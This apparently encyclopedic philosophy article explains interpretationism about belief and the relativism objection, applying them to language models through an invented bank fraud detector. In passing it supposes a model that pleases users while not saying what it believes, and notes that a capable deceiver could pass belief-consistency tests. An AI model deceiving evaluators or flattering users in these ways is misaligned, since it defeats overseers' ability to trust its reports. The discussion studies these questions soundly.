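# When interpreters of an AI system disagree: the relativism objection to interpretationism about belief

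## Interpretationism: belief as what the best interpretation attributes

Interpretationism is a view in the philosophy of mind about what it is to have a belief. It holds that a person, an animal or a machine believes something when the best interpretation of it attributes that belief. An interpretation assigns beliefs, desires and meanings to fit the facts about the system. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis developed the classic versions from the 1970s onward, mostly with human beings in mind. Alex Byrne, Devin Curry, Bruno Mölder and some others call the same view "interpretivism". More recently, philosophers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The view appeals partly because it doesn't require a believer to be conscious or to have any particular internal structure, but it ties belief to interpretation, and interpreters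 can disagree.

Beliefs are among the states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, and one can believe, hope, fear or suppose that it is true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why anyone trying to understand an AI system needs to know both the proposition and the attitude. If we know only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, we can't tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know that it represents an earthquake, we still need to find out whether it believes that one has happened or has one as a goal. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today treats rain as having a one in four chance.

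### A claim about what belief is

Everyone agrees that people find out about one another's beliefs by interpreting what they say and do. Interpretationism makes the stronger claim that there is no further state behind the best interpretation that the interpretation might miss. A diagnosis of measles, by contrast, can be wrong even if it is the best one available, because whether the patient has the virus doesn't depend on the diagnosis. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks of the physical facts and the facts about belief, "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how anyone could discover what a man called Karl believes.

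*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports William Child's distinction between a stronger, constitutive version of interpretationism and a weaker, non-constitutive one. On the constitutive version, having a belief consists in being suitably interpretable as having it. On the non-constitutive version, the two merely always go together. The paper also separates pure interpretationism, on which interpretability is enough by itself for belief, from supplemented versions, on which it is enough only when certain background conditions also hold.

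Interpretationism does not imply that a system believes whatever someone takes it to believe. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) gives the example of an ancient animist who thinks that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. This is a bad interpretation, because nothing independent of the fall shows when the apple has the desire. Someone who chats for an hour with ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, and credits it with beliefs makes the same sort of mistake. What a system believes therefore depends on what makes an interpretation the best one, and Davidson, Dennett and Lewis disagree about that.

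### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

Davidson named the programme "radical interpretation" in a 1973 article. The interpreter starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language or beliefs and relies only on behaviour. The most important evidence in that behaviour is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, Davidson calls this attitude of accepting a sentence as true "the crucial notion". An interpreter can often tell that a speaker accepts a sentence without knowing what the sentence means.

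Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose a stranger shouts "Ionlay!" (the word is Lewis's) whenever a large tawny dog comes into view. The word might mean that a lion is present, in which case the stranger keeps mistaking dogs for lions, or that a big animal is present, in which case the stranger is right every time. The behaviour fits both interpretations. Davidson's solution is charity, the rule that an interpretation should make the speaker largely rational and largely right. In words that Lewis quotes, the interpreter looks for a theory on which the speaker is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Davidson adds that the interpreter judges all this by the interpreter's own standards. The best interpretation is then the one that best balances charity with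 a reasonably simple, systematic account of the speaker's language.

Dennett's interpreter also works from behaviour, but the test is predictive success. To adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance is to treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess computer does this all the time, expecting it to guard its queen because it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat. If such predictions succeed reliably enough, Dennett counts the system as a believer, and the interpreter has no need to open it up and look for the beliefs. (Dennett later supported this with a theory of real patterns in behaviour.)

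Lewis gives the interpreter far more information: P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system. P includes every movement, every particle and field in Karl's body, Karl's whole physical history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. From P, the interpreter must "solve for the rest", which is Karl's beliefs and desires and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Lewis lists six constraints on a solution, two of which matter most for belief.

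One is a revised principle of charity. Crude charity would have Karl believe whatever we believe, which is unfair to someone who has seen different things. Lewis asks instead for a shared way of learning from evidence. There must be a single inductive method *I* such that, approximately,

*I*(our evidence) = our beliefs, and *I*(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs.

So the interpreter should attribute to Karl the errors we would have made if we had lived Karl's life. The match is only approximate because Karl's training may have altered the method too.

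The other is the rationalization principle, on which the ascribed beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does. Lewis puts this in terms of decision theory. What Karl does at a given moment should have an expected utility at least as high as that of any alternative open to him, calculated from the ascribed beliefs and desires.

Lewis draws these constraints from common sense. He argues that because everyone shares the concept of belief, the theory that defines it must also be shared, and that including specialist scientific findings would change the subject. He uses the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize the problem, and considers the device safe as long as it is optional. Lewis also allows that P may not settle everything. Two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, but some question about both of them might have two equally correct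 answers. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that the original problem was too individualistic, suited to a being who was the only one of its kind.

In the 1974 paper, Lewis says that Karl ought, in our opinion, to believe roughly what we would have believed in Karl's place. He then imagines someone protesting that this is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is hard to fault as advice to an interpreter, but it is less satisfactory as part of an account of what Karl believes, because another interpreter could give the same reply on behalf of a different opinion.

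### What an interpreter of a language model can inspect

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a model given "The cat sat on the" assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and so on. Repeatedly choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and running the model again produces a whole reply. The calculation depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training. During training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In a further phase, called fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the developers adjust the weights again to make good responses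 more likely. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations, by contrast, are the temporary numbers that the model computes as it turns a particular prompt into an output.

An interpreter of such a system can try different prompts and compare the replies, as Davidson and Dennett would. The interpreter may also be able to examine the system's internal activations, often with a probe, a small separate program that researchers train to read some feature off the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes on its activations, researchers could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. Such a correlation might play no part in producing the model's moves, so researchers also intervene on the activations. Chalmers reports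 that when they changed the activations from the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

Lewis considered solving for Karl an unreal task, since nobody has the whole physical truth about a person. Chalmers points out that we can come close to knowing all the algorithmic facts about an AI system, which makes the task practical. His version, which he calls computational interpretation, is to solve for a system's propositional attitudes given the computational facts about it and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history. This is Lewis's problem with computational facts in place of physical ones, and an interpreter must do much more than read transcripts to solve it.

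Computational interpretation does not presuppose interpretationism. Chalmers lists interpretationism as one of several theories that might explain how to get from the computational facts to the attitudes. On other theories, the attitudes depend on what an internal state carries information about, or on what training selected it to do. Chalmers groups interpretationism with theories on which the system's use of a state determines its content, and he observes that such theories often leave many indeterminacies.

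### The case for applying it to language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) challenge the idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. They call this idea bibliotechnism, and they defend it up to a point. A photocopied sentence gets its meaning from the original, and even a new sentence from a language model might inherit its meaning in a similar way, from the words in the training data and from the model's sensitivity to what makes text intelligible.

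Names are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Yet if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him, so there was no earlier reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald then consider whether the reference could come from the intentions of the people who rated the model's outputs, its creators, the writer of the prompt or the reader, and they find a difficulty with each. For instance, the name would still seem to refer even if a random process had produced the prompt.

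If the model itself intended to refer to Robespierre, there is no puzzle, and interpretationism offers one explanation of how it could have. Lederman and Mahowald say that a hypothesis about a system's attitudes explains its behaviour well when it is accurate, powerful (it yields predictions in many independently specifiable circumstances) and tractable (the predictions are easy to derive). A model told that Lu is a professor of French history will go on to say that Lu does research, teaches and reads French. A complete explanation in terms of weights and training data would be correct but far too unwieldy to use. The hypothesis that the model believes Lu to be a French history professor yields most of the same predictions with very little work.

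Their conclusion is conditional, since they do not endorse interpretationism, and one can also escape the puzzle by denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. *AI Wellbeing* goes further, concluding that every viable interpretationist theory implies that language agents (AI agents built around language models) have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They take the problem of instability most seriously. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and goals to the model. They sketch two replies, which interpret the same outputs quite differently. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps there is a single agent with one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and this agent does not always say what it believes.

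How unstable the models are is partly an empirical matter, and recent evidence favours the interpretationist. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many differently worded questions about the same case. They used medical records (does this patient have kidney disease?), transcripts of the deception game Werewolf, and descriptions of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in each domain they put 16 questions to the model, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred the degree of belief *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision *j* the assumed link was

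logit Pr(yes to *j*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ · logit(*z*),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, and *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ are fitted constants that depend on the question and not on the case. With the most capable models the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Less capable models did markedly worse.

The simple form of that equation matters because, as Smolin and Wilder note, if the link between *z* and the answers could take any shape, one number could encode any behaviour, and calling it a belief would mean nothing. The interpreter therefore has to restrict the link beforehand, and Smolin and Wilder take their restrictions from decision theory, much as Lewis did. The result is good evidence that capable models can be interpreted as believers on narrow questions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder leave aside the philosophical question of whether being interpretable in this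 way amounts to believing.

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that *p*, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme" (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). This is the interpretationist's definition of belief, stipulated as the meaning of a new word. Chalmers calls the position quasi-interpretivism. It lets people who reject interpretationism, as Chalmers says most philosophers do, discuss what a language model takes to be the case without first settling whether it has a mind. However, very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. By Chalmers's own account, a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can have one about the shape of the apartment. Congdon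 complains that quasi-beliefs are also unstable, since an instruction to play a villain can reverse them at once.

The new word leaves open which interpretation schemes are appropriate, and the older versions have a similar problem. For Davidson and Lewis, charity involves judging a speaker against the interpreter's own beliefs. Tractability means that predictions are easy to derive, but predictions that are easy for an engineer who knows how a model was trained may not be easy for someone who has only talked to it. Byrne's formulation avoids the problem by letting a single ideal interpreter decide. Without something like an ideal interpreter, two people could follow the same rules but credit the same language model with different beliefs because they know different things. The interpretationist would then have to say whose interpretation counts.

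## How two competent interpreters can reach incompatible accounts of one AI system

An interpreter has to work out a system's beliefs and desires together, because the system's behaviour depends on both. If the interpreter attributes different beliefs to the system, changing the attributed desires can often make up for it, and the new account fits the behaviour as well as the old one did.

### An invented fraud detector

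Suppose a model screens payments for a bank, flagging some as fraud and letting the rest through. Interpreters A and B have watched it make thousands of decisions, and both treat it as a rational agent that minimizes the expected cost of its mistakes. According to A, the model has a credence of 0.2 that a payment is fraudulent before it considers the details, and treats a missed fraud as four times as bad as a false alarm. According to B, it starts with a credence of 0.5 and treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

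A and B agree about how strongly the details of each payment count as evidence. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable those details are if the payment is fraudulent than if it is legitimate. By Bayes's rule, the odds of fraud after considering the details are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A rational agent then flags the payment exactly when

likelihood ratio × prior odds of fraud × (cost of a missed fraud ÷ cost of a false alarm) > 1.

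On A's account, the prior odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1/4, and the cost ratio is 4. On B's account, both are 1. The prior odds and the cost ratio multiply to 1 on either account, so the model flags a payment exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1. No flagging decision, actual or possible, can therefore favor one account over the other.

| Likelihood ratio | Credence in fraud, according to A | Credence in fraud, according to B | Decision |
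|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | let through |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | flag |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | flag |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.91 | flag |

But the two accounts are incompatible. When the likelihood ratio is 3, A holds that the model considers the payment more likely legitimate than not and flags it as a precaution, while B holds that the model considers it probably fraudulent. They disagree in this way about every payment with a ratio between 1 and 4.

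Economists are familiar with this trade-off. *Revealed Information* (2024) describes how, as an action becomes more attractive, an agent can take it equally often while being less optimistic about the state in which it is rewarded. Yamin, Tang and colleagues met the same problem in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) when they tried to infer what language models care about from the models' medical diagnoses. Different preferences can explain the same diagnosis if the probabilities differ too, so they also had to ask the models for probabilities.

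Adding a third option does not by itself rule out B's account. Suppose that the model can also send a payment to a human reviewer, and that A sets the cost of a review at half that of a false alarm. On A's account, the model should then ask for a review whenever the likelihood ratio is between about 0.57 and 4. B can't match this with a single cost of review, but can match it exactly by making the cost of reviewing a legitimate payment four times that of reviewing a fraudulent one. This is a reasonable assignment, since a review delays an honest customer. In general, an interpreter can multiply the prior credence in a state by any positive number, as long as the credences still sum to 1, and divide every cost in that state by the same number without changing any comparison of expected cost. (In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, as Ethan Bolker proved, a related freedom can remain even when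 we know all of an agent's preferences.) To rule B out, A needs a restriction on the costs, such as that a review costs the same whatever it finds. Yamin and colleagues make that assumption about the agent, but B can reject it.

### What more evidence would add

Suppose someone asks the model how likely the payment with a ratio of 3 is to be fraudulent, and it answers 75%. This matches the credence B attributes to the model, but A can explain the answer too. Perhaps the developers trained the model to give probabilities under a penalty that counted errors on fraudulent payments four times as heavily. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, a system with credence *p* then does best to answer 4*p* ÷ (1 + 3*p*). A attributes to the model a credence of 3/7 for this payment, for which the formula gives exactly 0.75.

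A's account has a precedent in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), which treats a classifier as an agent that forms beliefs by Bayes's rule and then reports whatever scores its training penalty favours. In the paper's pneumonia example, the scores matched the actual rates of pneumonia only after a correction for the penalty. If the fraud detector had answered 43% instead, B could have said that the developers adjusted its answers to match the bank's records, while its decisions still reflected a prior of 0.5.

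Evidence also suggests that a stated probability can leave out some of what a model acts on. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and other models from 2025 for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability had contained everything relevant that the model knew, adding the decision would not have improved predictions of whether the patient was ill. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though only slightly for the strongest models. Passing this test, and a further test of whether a model's choices shift with its stated probability, would show only that the model behaved like some roughly rational agent with that belief, and a capable enough deceiver could pass both tests too.

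Changing the stakes is a more promising test. If the bank tells the model to treat the two mistakes as equally bad, A expects it to flag only payments with a ratio above 4, while B expects no change. A shift to 4 would be good evidence for A's account, though B could still reply that the instruction had also changed the model's credence. If nothing changed, A could reply that the model hadn't taken in the instruction.

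Both replies have some support from real models. Yamin and colleagues found that instructions about costs usually moved a model's implied costs in the right direction, but sometimes too far, not far enough or the wrong way. Supplying accurate probabilities instead also changed the implied costs. Forecasts that assumed fixed costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit of supplying the probabilities. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used costs inferred from the new decisions. That second figure comes from fitting costs after the decisions were made, but it suggests that one prompt can alter both parts of an interpretation.

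Now suppose A and B learn that half the payments in the training data were fraudulent. B thinks the credence of 0.5 came from this mix. A points out that 20 in every 100 of the bank's payments are fraudulent, and that the developers discarded 60 of the 80 legitimate ones before training. Elkan showed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that developers can build unequal costs into an ordinary classifier by changing the mix of its training examples. For a cost ratio of 4, they should keep a quarter of the legitimate payments, as these developers did. The training data therefore fit both accounts. Elkan also argued that changing the mix has little effect on some standard learning methods, so neither interpreter can assume that the change affected this model.

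Developers can build in the costs by weighting the training penalty, or by training without weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) argues that weighting the penalty can reduce how much the training rewards the machine for learning. A model trained this way might therefore distinguish payments less finely, which A and B could check. But this would be evidence of how the developers built in the costs, and A and B could still disagree about whether the result was a belief or a preference.

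As a last resort, the interpreters could look inside the system. Suppose a probe finds a quantity in the activations that rises and falls with the likelihood ratio. To turn it into a probability of fraud, researchers have to train the probe on payments whose true status they know. If 20% of those payments are fraudulent, a well-calibrated probe will give 0.43 for our payment, and if half are, it will give 0.75, so the output depends on the researchers' choice of sample. Yamin and colleagues point out more generally that labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to read a probe's output as the model's own belief. A and B also disagree about the system's goals, and Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

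A better internal test would look for one component that the model also uses to predict how many frauds to expect, and another that changes only with the stakes. Finding both would be strong evidence, but researchers experimenting on real networks have found more than one internal account that fits the same behaviour.

A and B can't keep making such replies without adding claims that can be checked or complicating their accounts. A's reply about the training penalty is a claim about what the developers did, which they can confirm or deny. If the model also forecasts 200 frauds in the next 1,000 payments and bets accordingly, B has to attribute a different credence to it for each task, which makes B's account much more complex than A's. Enough varied evidence would probably clearly favour one account, but partly because that account was simpler, and interpreters may disagree about how much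 simplicity matters.

### What the interpreters are interpreting

Unlike A and B, who were talking about the same model and the same payment, interpreters of chatbots are often talking about different things. Suppose one person tests a language model in thousands of conversations and concludes that it has no settled view on rent control. Another reads a single conversation, in which a user has asked for a fierce opponent of rent control, and concludes that it is sure the policy does harm. Both may be right, since the first conclusion is about the model in general and the second is about a conversation or a character in it. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot built on it.

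Chalmers has asked what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. As Beckmann and Butlin report in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he rejects the model as an answer, partly because it behaves too differently in different contexts for one characterization to fit it. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, since servers in New York and Texas may process successive steps of one conversation while each handles many others at once. He answers that we are talking to a thread, which, in the definition Congdon quotes, is a series of instances of a model, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before it. A thread can continue even if the provider switches to a different model halfway through.

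Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is a single model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. They argue that a model's later steps draw on the stored results of its earlier processing, and not only on the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, for example, 64,000 connections carry information from the first 100 tokens into the processing of the next one. A different model that takes over the conversation gets only the text. The choice of subject affects which beliefs an interpreter should attribute. If one model asserts something and its replacement denies it, a single subject has changed its mind or contradicted itself on Chalmers's view, whereas two subjects disagree on Beckmann and Butlin's.

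An interpretationist cannot settle on an entity first and interpret it afterwards, because the two tasks overlap. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Interpreters who disagree about which beliefs make sense of a transcript may therefore also disagree about how many believers there are.

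Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe two friends playing a Ruthless Queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps us predict the game. But Keeling and Street don't count four minds, because an account with only the two players' minds is simpler and more robust. They argue that in conversations with language models, however, the character itself plausibly has a mind, which belongs to the conversation and not to any one language model. Someone who says that the language model is only pretending to be the character really disagrees with them, even though the two sides attribute beliefs to different things.

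Interpreters therefore need to check that they are talking about the same entity, time and proposition. Many apparent conflicts will disappear when they do, but the one in the fraud case will remain, because A and B give different accounts of one model's credence about one payment.

### Why competent interpreters disagree

The most ordinary reason two competent interpreters disagree is that they have seen different evidence. One may have read only transcripts, while the other has also examined activations. They can share their evidence, and full information would remove this source of disagreement.

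Two competent interpreters, A and B, can disagree about what counts as evidence, as Davidson and Lewis did. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from plain observations of what ChatGPT does, such as answering a question, and argue that studying a model's internal mechanisms can't help us discover its mental states. Chalmers thinks such study may help a great deal. Cappelen and Dever remark that the lack of an agreed method is about the only thing everyone in this debate would agree on. If A and B differ in this way, giving them both the same activations won't resolve their disagreement.

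Interpreters also disagree because they have different beliefs about the world, and charity leads them to attribute those beliefs to the system. Suppose A thinks that 20% of the bank's payments are fraudulent, and B thinks that half are. Each wants to interpret the model as largely right, so A attributes to it a credence of 0.2 that a given payment is fraudulent, and B attributes a credence of 0.5. Each then attributes whatever costs fit the model's flags. If both learned the true rate, they would no longer disagree for this reason.

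But charity also covers values, since Davidson's interpreter tries to interpret the subject as a lover of the good. A may think that a missed fraud, which can empty someone's savings, really is four times as bad as a false alarm, while B thinks that wrongly blocking someone's rent payment is just as bad as missing a fraud. More facts may not settle this moral disagreement. Lewis's version of charity, on which we attribute the beliefs we would have formed on the system's evidence, has a similar weakness if A and B learn from evidence in different ways.

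Interpreters can have unequal evidence because one knows less about the model's training. An interpreter who doesn't know that the developers discarded legitimate payments may misread the model, but can correct the mistake after finding out. Two interpreters who both know the model's whole history can still disagree about how much the training should count. In training, 75% of the payments that produced the same internal state as our payment were fraudulent, but at the bank only 43% are. Chalmers notes that some theories of mental content rely on correlations in the environment where a system evolved or learned, while others rely more on its current environment. An interpreter influenced by the first kind of theory will favour 75%, and one influenced by the second will favour 43%.

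Even with full information, interpreters can still differ in their aims. The bank's engineers want to know how many flags to expect tomorrow, and B's account, with its even odds and equal costs, is slightly easier to use. A customer with a blocked payment wants to know why it was blocked, including whether the model took it for a probable fraud or was only being careful. Chalmers accepts that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict better than an account of its beliefs and goals, but he thinks the second kind of account can give reasons and reveal generalizations that the first misses. If A and B only wanted two descriptions for two purposes, they could keep both. An interpretationist faces a conflict because A's account might be the best interpretation for one purpose and B's for another.

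Finally, interpreters can have different conceptions of belief, as in a parable by Devin Curry. Suppose that the model consistently answers 43% when asked about our payment, but acts in every other way like an agent with a credence of 75%. An interpreter who thinks that believing something is mainly being ready to say it sincerely will go by the answer, while one who thinks that it is mainly being ready to act on it will go by the actions. They could know every fact about the model and still disagree. Chalmers suspects that such disputes are at least partly verbal, because there are several notions near the ordinary word "belief". If he is right, A and B could drop the word, say which notion each of them meant, and find that they agreed about the model. But an interpretationist who wants to say what the model believes, in the ordinary sense, still has to choose between these notions. Goldstein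 and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that our existing concepts don't determinately apply to them, in which case there may be no correct choice.

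## The objection: does disagreement show error, indeterminacy or relativity?

When two doctors disagree about whether a patient has measles, nobody concludes that the patient has it for one doctor and not for the other. Interpretationists can't treat the disagreement between A and B so lightly, because on their view the best interpretation of the model settles what it believes. The relativism objection turns this difficulty into an argument:

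1. The best interpretation of a system fixes what the system believes.
2. Which interpretation is best depends on the interpreter's background knowledge.
3. Competent interpreters can differ so much in background knowledge that incompatible interpretations of one system are best.
4. So what the system believes varies with the interpreter.

Background knowledge here covers everything an interpreter brings to the case, including values and a conception of belief.

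Debates about language models already include the kind of disagreement premise 3 describes. Leighton observes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that most people who argue about whether language models take part in language agree about how the models function. They reach different verdicts because some require a speaker to have certain intentions, others causal links to the world, and others a biological function. Leighton's topic is meaning, but people who agree about how a model works can disagree about its beliefs for similar reasons.

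### Where the replies attack

One can reject premise 1 by saying that a belief is an inner state that plays a certain role in the system, however anyone interprets it. Curry (2020) says in *Interpretivism and norms* that most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists hold a similar view. This reply answers the objection, but it abandons interpretationism.

Interpretationists who want a single answer usually attack premise 2. Some say that what a system believes is settled by the verdict of one ideal interpreter, whatever A and B know. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, illustrates the idea with a parallel account of moral goodness, on which something is good if an idealized impartial observer would judge it good, so someone from a very different society who disagrees with that observer is mistaken. Dennett appeals to patterns in behaviour, since how well an interpretation predicts is not up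 to the person using it. Others hold that some contents are more natural than others, and so more eligible to be what a system believes, whoever is interpreting it.

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* rejects premise 2 for a further reason. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we could not understand it, and the paper suggests that this is because lions have different interests from ours. A correct interpretation of the lion should surely depend on the lion's interests, not on those peculiar to the interpreter. This is a good reply to an interpreter who reads human concerns into a lion. It doesn't help with A and B, though, because both are trying to capture what matters to the model, and they disagree about what that is.

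Bruno Mölder's reply, as Curry describes it, lies somewhere in between. A correct attribution is one that ordinary interpreters in the community would make and would not need to revise. One interpreter's peculiarities then don't matter, but Mölder doesn't say how to pick out the community. The bank's engineers, fraud investigators and customers might have different habits of interpretation, and premise 2 would then be true of communities.

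Premise 3 has two parts, and one can deny either. Those who expect convergence accept that actual interpreters differ, but say that interpreters with full information who made no mistakes would agree. Those who compare belief with measurement say that the rival interpretations are compatible, just as 0° Celsius and 32° Fahrenheit are. Curry accepts the conclusion that belief varies with the interpreter, but he rejects premise 1. In his view, an attribution is true if the believer fits the conception of belief that the interpreter actually uses, even if a different conception would give a better interpretation.

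### Three diagnoses of one disagreement

Suppose the fraud detector flags a payment whose details are three times as likely if it is fraudulent as if it is legitimate. A attributes to the model a credence of 0.43 that the payment is fraudulent, and B attributes 0.75. An auditor writing a report on the case can find no fault with either of them, but might still reach any of three conclusions.

On the first diagnosis, error, an attribution of belief is simply true or false, and at least one interpreter is wrong. A and B contradict each other, and both may be wrong. A credence of 0.6 would also fit the flags if the model started at one in three and treated a missed fraud as twice as bad as a false alarm. The model has a true credence even if nobody ever learns it, so the auditor should report that credence or, failing that, say that nobody knows it.

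Indeterminacy means that there is no such fact for anyone. Several interpretations are acceptable, and the same ones are acceptable for every interpreter. An attribution is determinately true if all the acceptable interpretations include it, determinately false if none does, and neither if they differ. Suppose A's and B's accounts are the only acceptable ones. When the likelihood ratio is 10, both give a credence above one half, so the model determinately considers the payment more likely fraudulent than not. When the ratio is 3, the accounts differ, so it is indeterminate whether the model does. A and B still contradict each other about that payment, but neither claim is determinately true, so each says more than the facts support.

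The auditor can still report a good deal. On both accounts, the model either considers this payment probably fraudulent or treats a missed fraud as worse than a false alarm. That statement is determinately true, although neither half of it is. How much else is determinate depends on how many interpretations are acceptable. An interpreter C might say that the model starts with a credence of 0.01 and treats a missed fraud as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This account also fits every flag, but it puts the model's credence at only 0.09 when the ratio is 10. If C's account is acceptable, it is no longer determinate that the model considers even that payment probably fraudulent.

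On the third diagnosis, relativity, an attribution of belief is true or false only once we specify an interpreter. "The model believes that *p*" is true relative to an interpreter if the best interpretation given that interpreter's background knowledge attributes the belief that *p*. No interpreter is the correct one to specify. A's and B's claims are then each true relative to the person who makes them, and they no longer contradict each other once both have named the interpreter they mean. The auditor also has to name an interpreter. If the customer asks whether the model believed the payment was probably fraudulent, the auditor can answer "not on A's interpretation, but yes on B's".

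The difference between indeterminacy and relativity therefore affects what A can say. If the model's credence is indeterminate, A should stop saying that it is 0.43, but if it is relative to an interpretation, A can correctly keep saying so as long as everyone understands whose interpretation is meant.

### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

W. V. O. Quine made indeterminacy famous with a thesis about translation. He imagined a linguist translating a completely unfamiliar language from its speakers' behaviour. The linguist could always produce more than one translation, and, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, "nothing objective in the world can decide which translation is the right one".

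Byrne points out that Quine's argument would be the same if the translator were God, so it doesn't depend on how little the linguist can find out. As Byrne reconstructs it, Quine argues that people's dispositions to behave don't determine what their words mean, and that nothing else could, so there are no facts about what their words mean. The second premise is easier to reject. Someone who thinks that a system's internal workings or history also help determine meaning can accept that behaviour leaves several translations open and still expect one of them to be right. Chalmers's interpreter, who can use a language model's weights and activations, is in this position.

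Davidson accepts much of what Quine says and gives a simple example. We normally take "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. Suppose we instead take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. The two changes cancel out, much as a different prior credence and different costs do in the fraud case, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If we make such changes throughout the language, every sentence keeps its truth conditions and its logical relations to other sentences. Davidson argues that because people communicate in whole sentences, no evidence could favour one way of connecting the words to the world over the other. The interpreter only has to avoid mixing them.

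Davidson's other example is closer to the dispute between A and B. He often disagrees with other people about whether something is green or blue, and always about the same range of colours. Perhaps he has false beliefs about the colours of those things, and some of his statements about them are false. Or perhaps he uses the words "green" and "blue" slightly differently from everyone else, and those statements are true. An interpreter can accept either explanation by adjusting the rest of the interpretation, and there may be no way to decide between them.

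Davidson doesn't conclude that beliefs are unreal, or that he fails to know his own. He thinks indeterminacy differs from the case of two contradictory scientific theories that both fit all the evidence, because equally good interpretations of a person don't contradict each other. This claim is easier to accept about Rome than about colours, where one interpretation attributes a false belief to the person and the other doesn't.

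### Could two ideal interpretations tie?

Dennett thought that Davidson had made indeterminacy seem milder than it is. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines Brown and Jones, who have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella. They agree broadly about her beliefs and desires but not about every detail, so they sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Both interpretations predict well over the long run. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that would help either of them improve. Dennett says that in that case no deeper fact could make only one of the interpretations a description of Ella's real beliefs.

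Dennett says the same when much more is at stake. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones disagrees, and Ella kills herself. Jones can attribute his failed prediction to noise, as Brown did after being wrong about dinner. Dennett admits that a close look at the moments before her death would favour Brown. But he argues that predicting such details earlier would have meant examining her physical workings instead of her beliefs and desires, and both interpreters had agreed to treat those workings as noise.

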